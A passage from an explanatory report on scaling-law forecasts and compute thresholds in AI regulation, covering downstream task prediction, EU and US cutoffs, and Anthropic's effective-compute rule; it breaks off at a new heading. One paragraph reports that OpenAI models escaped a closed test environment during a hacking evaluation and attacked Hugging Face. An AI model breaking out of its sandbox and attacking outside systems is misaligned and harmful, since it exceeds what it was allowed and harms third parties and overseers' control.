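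Even a full set of registered forecasts would come mostly from teams that plan carefully and expect to succeed. It would show what scaling fits can achieve under good conditions, but not how they would perform across a whole industry.

### What an outside regulator lacks

A regulator can't hold the training recipe constant, tune the small models or correct a run that departs from the fitted curve. It usually can't see the small runs either. If it pools the results that companies publish, differences between recipes will hide the effect it is trying to measure.

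Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how large those differences can be. The company, which develops coding models, fitted curves to its own runs and compared them with four leading models whose weights are public. It measured loss per byte of text so that differences in tokenization wouldn't affect the comparison. Magic's recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1/48 of the compute on private code, 1/45 on research papers and 1/127 on mathematics problems. Across all four models and the three kinds of text, it needed between 1/127 and 1/15 of the compute.

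A regulator could know DeepSeek's curve perfectly and still set a cutoff about 50 times too high to catch an equally good model from Magic. It couldn't correct for the difference with a single multiplier, because the difference depends on which text the models are tested on.

A regulator could require each developer to submit a forecast before a large run, along with the small runs used to make it. Developers are best able to make these forecasts, and the final loss would soon show whether they were right. But a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could choose, from several curves that fit equally well, the one that predicts the weakest performance. The regulator would need the data to refit the curves itself, and there would have to be consequences for developers whose large models repeatedly turn out better than they predicted.

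## Predicting task scores from small models

The forecasts in the last section were mostly of loss, and the best were very accurate. The evidence is much more mixed for predicting a model's score on a particular task from its loss. Researchers call such tasks "downstream" because they come after pretraining.

### How often scores follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested models trained on several large collections of text. For each task they checked whether the scores lay close to the curve

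y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way.

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. On some tasks the score got worse as loss improved, and on others it changed direction. Some tasks improved too erratically for a useful fit, and some showed no trend. In the last group, which they call breakthrough tasks, scores stayed near chance and then rose steeply.

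Tasks outside the 39% may still be possible to forecast. Breakthrough tasks follow an S-shaped curve, and other researchers have had some success fitting such curves. The 39% figure also comes from a single team's models and tests.

The choice of text for measuring loss could change which training data appeared better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

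The set-up of the task also affected the trends. Two teams tested ten of the same tasks and found clearly different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The teams used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

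Loss predicts task scores better when all the models share the same training data, as in the small-run comparisons that Lourie and colleagues later recommended.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why scores on these tests are harder to predict than loss. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct text, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options offered, because the model's answer is the option with the highest probability.

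In the invented example below, three models of increasing size answer one question with four options. The large model appears twice, with its remaining probability spread in two different ways. Each row adds up to less than 1 because some probability goes to text that isn't among the options.

| Model | Right option | Likeliest wrong option | Each of the other two | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
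| Small | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | wrong |
| Large, first case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | right |
| Large, second case | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.02 | wrong |

The probability of the right option doubles at each step, so a fit to the small and medium models could correctly predict 0.40 for the large one. But a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.40 could still answer either correctly or incorrectly.

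Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the science test Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when models were scored by the log probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when models were scored by the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

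These fluctuations don't simply cancel out over a long test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is competing with the right answer, so the average probability on wrong options is a poor predictor of the score. But correlations for single questions make whole tests look less predictable than they are. Some forecasts have come within a point of the final score on a test of 14,000 questions.

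### Jumps that come from the test

Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a well-known case in which smaller models appeared unable to solve a set of modular arithmetic problems, but accuracy began to rise suddenly after about 10^22 FLOP of training. Policymakers worry that a harmful ability, such as deception, could emerge without warning.

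As Schaeffer and colleagues note, a jump in a task score can come from the scoring rule or from too few test items. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11% and 35%. The score seems to jump even though accuracy on single tokens improves steadily.

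A short test can also hide gradual progress. Suppose five models of increasing size have true success rates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. On a test of 50 problems, the first three would have a 95%, 86% and 61% chance of scoring zero, and the fifth would have a 0.5% chance. The results would probably show several zeros followed by a sudden rise. Making many attempts at each problem, as OpenAI did in its coding forecast for GPT-4, would reveal the low success rates but would take more compute.

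The answer format can also produce a jump in scores. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, asked the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. Scores rose gradually with scale when they compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer. When the prompt listed all the options and the model had to reply with a letter, scores stayed at chance until partway through the training of much larger models, then rose rapidly on every task at once.

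Scores rose at about 70,000 training steps for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 20,000 for one with 13 billion. By the 6·N·D rule, both points correspond to about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, although two models are too few to establish a general threshold. Because scores rose together on unrelated subjects, the models had probably learned to answer with letters rather than suddenly learned the subjects. Answering with letters was still a new ability, and the team's small models, trained with at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP, did not show it.

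### Jumps that a smooth curve can't foresee

Better scoring rules remove some jumps but not all of them, according to Lourie and colleagues' later work. A plain power law can't anticipate the rest, because it has a single exponent and extends the trend in the small runs to every larger scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula whose exponent can change. With one break it is

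y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is an error rate or another measure of performance, x is a measure of scale such as compute or the amount of data, and a is the floor. The break happens around scale d. Far below d, the last factor is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, that factor approaches (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. If c₁ is negative, performance can get worse with scale. The number f sets how gradual the break is, and each further break adds another factor of the same kind.

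Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and the largest run in the fit is at one tenth of d. If f is 1, the break already lowers that run's excess error by about 5%, which a careful developer might detect. If f is 0.1, the break lowers it by less than one part in a billion. In that case, no developer could work out where the break is or how large it will be from a realistic number of small runs.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on small models learning to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation without noise, the fit still needed runs with at least 415 examples.

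The formula is still useful once a break in the scaling trend has begun. It extrapolated more accurately than four other formulas on 69% of the image tasks in a standard collection and 75% of the language tasks. But if small models all fail a task and show no improvement with size, that gives a regulator only weak evidence that larger models will fail too.

### Forecasts that worked

Scores on many tasks improve smoothly enough to forecast. In 2022, Ivgi and colleagues adapted small models to a range of language tasks and found power laws for some but not others. Where a power law held, it could help a developer choose between designs without training a large model, although tuning and repeated runs offset part of the compute saved.

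Bhagia and colleagues used 16 small training runs to predict the task scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models had between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained for four different lengths of time. The larger models were trained on the same mix of data, with about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16 runs.

The method has two steps, like Meta's, but the first uses the size-and-data formula to predict a task loss. This loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answers. The table shows the errors in the predicted scores, in percentage points.

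| Task | Questions | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
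| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecast errors differ far more between tasks when measured in compute. Under the fitted formulas, if parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, the 0.6-point error on MMLU corresponds to a change of about 25% in compute, and the 10.4-point error on ARC-Challenge to a factor of more than 1,000. The ARC-Challenge forecast was too low, so a regulator who used it to estimate the compute needed for the model's actual score would have set the cutoff more than 1,000 times too high.

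To try to predict which forecasts would fail, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the results of the largest of their small models fluctuated near the end of its training. They found that tasks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors. The check is only a rough guide, since CommonsenseQA's task loss fluctuated more than ARC-Challenge's but its forecast error was less than a third as large.

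They also tried two replacements for task loss. Using the loss on ordinary web text cut the ARC-Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points but raised the MMLU errors to 1.1 and 2.6. The other replacement accounted for the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation suggests. It converted into scores more accurately on average, but the whole forecast's MMLU errors rose to 9.0 and 10.4 points.

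The second replacement did badly partly because its values covered a narrow range. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83%, so a tiny error in the first step could cause a large error in the forecast. None of the three measures was best on every task, and a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the result.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate loss and predict scores directly from compute:

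−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The formula for Q closely resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding score. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula for Q to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve tests, and ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Caballero's formula with one break had an average error of 2.5 points, and each formula was more accurate on six of the tests.

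Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step forecasts are less accurate because their errors compound. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they combined their two steps into one. The number of steps probably matters less than the amount of data per fitted parameter. Bhagia's one-step formula had seven parameters fitted to 16 runs, while Krajewski's has two and was fitted to many more runs. Krajewski's formula was also extrapolated over a far shorter distance.

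Krajewski's method leaves out runs that score less than 5 points above guessing, so it can't forecast a task on which all the small models fail. *Hinted Scaling Laws* avoids this problem by giving models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak models can solve some problems. Scores rose smoothly with both help and compute. The paper fits one S-shaped surface to all the results and uses it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

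Their most accurate version mixed each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt. Using Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, it predicted the GSM8K score of a 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points. The true score was 25.9%, and a standard fit to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low. Using one random seed per model size, instead of averaging over several, raised the mean error over fits to different parts of the ladder from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

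This is the most promising result for tasks that small models can't do, but it assumes that help and compute still substitute for each other in the same way at larger scales. It also requires a verified solution to each problem.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of public models to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Because it uses scores from earlier in training, it is better suited to monitoring a run than to deciding whether to start one.

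*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates a score near the top of the range developers have reached with a given amount of pretraining compute. This is more useful for setting a cutoff than an average score, because post-training can add a lot to a model's scores.

### Dangerous capabilities

These successes are on tests of common sense, school subjects, mathematics and ordinary programming. Very few published studies, if any, have used small training runs to predict a larger model's cyber or biology abilities and then checked the prediction. *Hinted Scaling Laws* recommends trying its method on safety evaluations but doesn't do so. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers hadn't tested earlier methods even on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

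Cost makes such tests difficult. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-range evaluation, a simulated attack on a computer network, costs about $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model. Fifty attempts would cost at least $150,000, and a model with a true success rate of 2% would still fail all fifty more than a third of the time. Cheaper cybersecurity questions would allow larger samples, but success on them may not show that a model can carry out an attack.

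In biology, the danger itself is also hard to measure. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found few empirical studies of whether language models help people with laboratory work that could lead to harm. It also warned that smaller models sometimes match or beat larger ones, and that specialised biological tools need much less compute than general-purpose models. A fit to general-purpose language models would be of little help in predicting what those tools can do.

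*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts dangerous behaviour for larger numbers of queries rather than for larger models. A model might give only safe answers in a small test and then help someone make a dangerous chemical after answering billions of requests. The researchers estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test. These forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release an existing model, but they don't predict what a larger one will be able to do.

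Some safety plans already rely on forecasts of how model capabilities change with training compute. The *pre frontier safety framework* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls for using scaling laws to estimate how much compute a developer's models would need to exceed set benchmark scores. It sets those scores conservatively because simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to risky capabilities, and it still requires regular tests during development. If a forecast underestimates a capability, the developer may prepare late but can still discover the capability through these tests.

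## Compute cutoffs in law and in one company's safety policy

The compute cutoffs now in law are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in several American states. Neither the laws nor their official explanations contain a scaling fit. Legislators appear to have picked round numbers close to the largest training runs of 2023. But one rule in the safety policy of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was based on a fitted curve. It called for new safety tests whenever a model's effective compute had risen fourfold.

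### Where the numbers came from

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, text as of July 27, 2026) includes any model with "high impact capabilities" in this category and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls compute one approximation of capability and describes the figure as an initial threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception.

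The European Commission says in its published Q&A that the cutoff should capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros. When negotiators settled the text in December 2023, the cutoff was just low enough to include the leading public model, GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimated had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP, more than any publicly known model had taken to train at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the cutoff was 10^23 FLOP. Both figures were provisional, since the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

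California kept the higher cutoff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill passed, says the bill defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a similar one in Illinois.

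| Rule | Cutoff (FLOP) | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | in force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | revoked January 2025 | Notify the government of training plans, report security measures and the results of adversarial tests |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | in force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
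| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | takes effect January 2027 | For large developers, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 has a second cutoff, based on revenue. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. In all four rules, exceeding the compute cutoff triggers requirements, but none forbids training a model above it.

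Legislators could hardly have used a scaling fit to choose between 10^25 and 10^26. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, at 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss is 1.912 at 10^25, the European cutoff, and 1.880 at 10^26, the American one. These losses differ by 1.7%, while the forecasts that Choshen and colleagues tested were typically off by about 4% at best. Legislators avoided this problem by never naming a loss or a capability that the cutoff should correspond to, so nobody can calculate how far the cutoff is from where it should be.

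### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute cutoffs as a way to decide which models to look at, partly because outsiders can check compute. An Nvidia A100, a common chip of that period, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of them would take about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. The data centre's owner would notice a job of that size without seeing the model or its training data.

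They add that a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model, so evading the rule still partly serves its purpose. Training with more compute also costs more, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would generally base safeguards on test results. They would accept compute-based safeguards as a precaution, provided a developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

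Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the existing cutoffs are shortsighted and likely to fail. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Better data, training on a stronger model's outputs and using more computation for each answer all add capability that training compute barely reflects. Hooker also argues that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If governments use compute at all, Hooker would prefer cutoffs that change as the field advances and an index that combines several measures of risk.

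Heim and Koessler reply that critics misdescribe the laws, which mostly use compute to decide which models to examine and leave the outcome open. That answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the cutoff, which nobody has to report. The Commission can classify such a model itself, but it first has to learn that the model deserves attention, and the cutoff was supposed to provide that information.

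Heim and Koessler also disagree with the AI Act about which compute to count. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, a range that includes the factor of 10 between the European and American thresholds. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which weakens the argument that compute used after pretraining is too small to matter.

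Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of Hooker's objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which includes a compute cutoff.

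Whether a rule works depends on more than its compute cutoff. KQED reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment during a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this, and it still wouldn't have with a lower compute cutoff. The law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes behaviour in this kind of safety test.

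Some legislators have tried measures other than compute. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is easy to audit, but as chips get cheaper the same budget buys more training.

### How a fixed cutoff ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so models trained at a fixed compute cutoff become more capable over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP two years later.

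They began by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They assumed that this score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing its methods, and b measures the quality of those methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each generation share a recipe. Among leading models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year. That yearly rise adds as much capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

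Each Llama generation supplied only four models, so the rate at which cutoffs become outdated is itself a forecast from a few training runs. Small differences in k greatly change the estimated yearly gain because k is the divisor in an exponent. The gain is about 4-fold using Llama 2's k of 0.20 and about 20-fold using Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Across all three generations, including the confidence interval for each, it ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold.

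| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | bottom of the range | 10^26 | never |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 | 6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | average of three generations | 3 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50-fold | top of the range | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

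Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the range would be 1 to 10, which still puts the two-year figure between 10^24 and 10^26. A value near 1 is hard to believe, given how much less compute Magic and Marin needed for their newer recipes.

The calculation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If real methods behave like this, experiments on small models will understate how quickly a cutoff near the frontier goes out of date.

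Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the cutoff when necessary and mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons, which suggests lowering it as methods improve. But its stated aim is for the cutoff to reflect "the state of the art", which could mean raising it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. A cutoff meant to follow the largest models would rise at that rate, from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. One meant to track a fixed level of capability would fall by a factor of six each year, reaching 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period, nearly 600 times lower than the first.

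Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower the threshold. They see reason to raise it if the models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if falling costs bring in many small developers who would struggle to comply. The Commission has not changed the threshold so far.

California made its figure harder to change. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year. The state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as January 1, 2027.

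According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must also consider whether a definition lets developers tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, while capability tests do badly, so the review may well end with another FLOP threshold.

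### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a later clarification confirmed that the totals include post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov revises an earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models were below 10^26. Nesov also points out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, sold as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

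This matters for SB 53 because most of its duties apply model by model. A developer becomes subject to the law by training, or starting to train, one model above 10^26 FLOP. But it must publish transparency reports only for its frontier models, and must report critical incidents only if they involve one. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law encourages reports on other models but doesn't require them. If the state counts compute as Anthropic does, most of the year's Claude models were not legally "frontier models". Anthropic publishes long safety documents with its models anyway, but a more secretive company with equally efficient methods would not have to.

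The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP held up better because it was lower, so it still covered models well under 10^26. Legislators did not base it on a better calculation. The threshold's advantage may not last, because if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP will take less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

In the post, backslashN is more pessimistic and concludes that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters may already be too late to catch dangerous projects. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses, but the reasoning is sound because, although better methods lower the compute needed for every capability, the most dangerous ones may still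 require a cluster large enough to notice.

California may come to rely less on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopts them, basic rules will apply to developers both above and below the threshold.

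### How many models will cross

Efficient models fall below a fixed cutoff, but growing budgets push more models over it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% intervals that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. They expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

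Supervising three hundred models would be a very different job for the Commission from supervising the handful of companies described in its explanation of the AI Act. Many of those models would also be far behind the leaders by then. Kumar and Manning therefore looked at a moving cutoff, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier number of models, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 new ones a year between 2025 and 2028.

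A moving cutoff would depend on the size of the largest training run, which developers often keep secret. A company planning a model also couldn't be sure whether it would be covered, because a rival's larger run might raise the cutoff before training finished. That conflicts with California's aim of letting developers know early. A moving cutoff would also miss some efficient models. If the largest run used 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the cutoff would be 2 × 10^26, above the compute used for most of the Claude models that Kaplan described.

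Kaplan's disclosure is also a reason to treat the forecasts with caution. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers who count models above a compute threshold rely on outside estimates. If those estimates have been too high for other companies as well, fewer models have crossed 10^26 FLOP than they suggest.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also committed to test at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. The company aimed for a sixfold safety margin so that it would have warning well before a model reached the dangerous level.

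Anthropic's policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. To measure it, the company proposed tracking how capabilities scale, for example by loss on a set of test texts. This requires a scaling fit for an older training recipe. A developer finds the new model's loss on that curve and reads off the corresponding compute, as a regulator would to turn a target loss into a cutoff.

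Suppose the old recipe follows the hypothetical curve from the start of this discussion, with a floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.1 and a loss of 2.10 at 10^25 FLOP. A new model that reaches a loss of 2.10 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. The next model passes the threshold of four times that effective compute when its loss falls to 2.05.

On real curves, the drop in loss can be even smaller. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.02, or 1%. Marin's forecasts for its seven larger Delphi runs were off by 0.018 on average, and those forecasts were unusually accurate. The estimate also depends on the fitted exponent: if it were 0.15 instead of 0.1, with the same floor, the drop from 2.10 to 2.05 would count as a 2.5-fold increase, and the rule wouldn't require a test.

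Such errors matter less for Anthropic's rule than for a law. Anthropic has access to the training runs, can refit the curve at any time, and needs only the ratio between two neighbouring models, so it doesn't have to extrapolate by a factor of thousands. A wrong estimate delays a test until the next model or the next scheduled date. If larger runs multiply leading developers' effective compute by four each year and better methods multiply it by six, it grows 24-fold a year and passes the rule's threshold about every five months.

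### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet decision

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which clearly outperformed its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus. On the company's own test of fixing and extending software, the new model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus. Anthropic decided that the new model had not reached the fourfold mark, so the policy didn't require the full set of dangerous-capability tests, though the company ran some safety tests anyway.

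The decision was hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic published neither the losses nor the curve. It also exposed an ambiguity, because better fine-tuning should raise effective compute as the policy defines it but has no effect on pretraining loss. A developer who measures only loss could release a much more capable model and correctly report that its measured effective compute had barely changed. The rule would catch such a model only through its three-month clock.

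The capability scores that Ho and colleagues published later include the effects of post-training and allow a rough check. Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. Dividing the difference of 0.14 by the average k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a 2.3-fold increase in effective compute. Using the three values of k separately gives increases of 2.0-fold to 3.2-fold. Anthropic's decision therefore looks right even on the broader reading of its rule, although the scores themselves have errors.

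Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, with a score of 1.97. By the same arithmetic, it had 2.6 times the effective compute of the June version and about 6 times that of Opus, the last model to go through the full tests. A rule based only on the increase from one release to the next would never have required a test. Anthropic did evaluate the October model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

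Some of the public argument was about releases. Critics recalled that Anthropic had given people the impression it would not release a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. The company had made no firm public commitment to that effect, and the fourfold rule only determined when to test models, not whether to release them.

### What happened to the rule

The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the factor of four but applied it to a different measure. Anthropic would run a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It defined this as either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, such as coding and science, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The company explained that the old three-month schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize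 the frequency of tests over their quality.

The new version compared each model with the last one fully assessed, so that a series of small steps could not avoid a new assessment. It also moved from average loss towards performance on the tasks that matter, which brings back the problem of forecasting task scores. Anthropic acknowledged that how to measure effective compute was still an open research question. The method assumes that equal gains on ordinary tests mean equal gains in dangerous capabilities, and the policy allowed adjustments where that seemed doubtful.

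Anthropic applied this rule in August 2025, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. It ran many of the tests voluntarily.

By 2026 Anthropic was also tracking progress with an index that doesn't require a loss curve. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview used an index based on the work of Ho and colleagues. It combines internal and public benchmarks into one score and can score a model tested on only some of them. Kaplan's December article shows the index over time alongside pretraining loss.

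An index like this reflects the effects of post-training, which loss does not, but a developer can calculate it only after the model exists. Ho and colleagues tested whether their version could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually did so within two to three months. When the pace hadn't changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

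## The proposed limits on pretraining loss

The compute cutoffs in the last section don't stop a developer from training a larger model. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a rule that would do so. Leading developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Setting a loss limit doesn't require converting loss into compute, which causes much of the error in a compute cutoff. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the public evidence for choosing it comes mainly from 13 OpenAI models.

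### What Pachocki proposed

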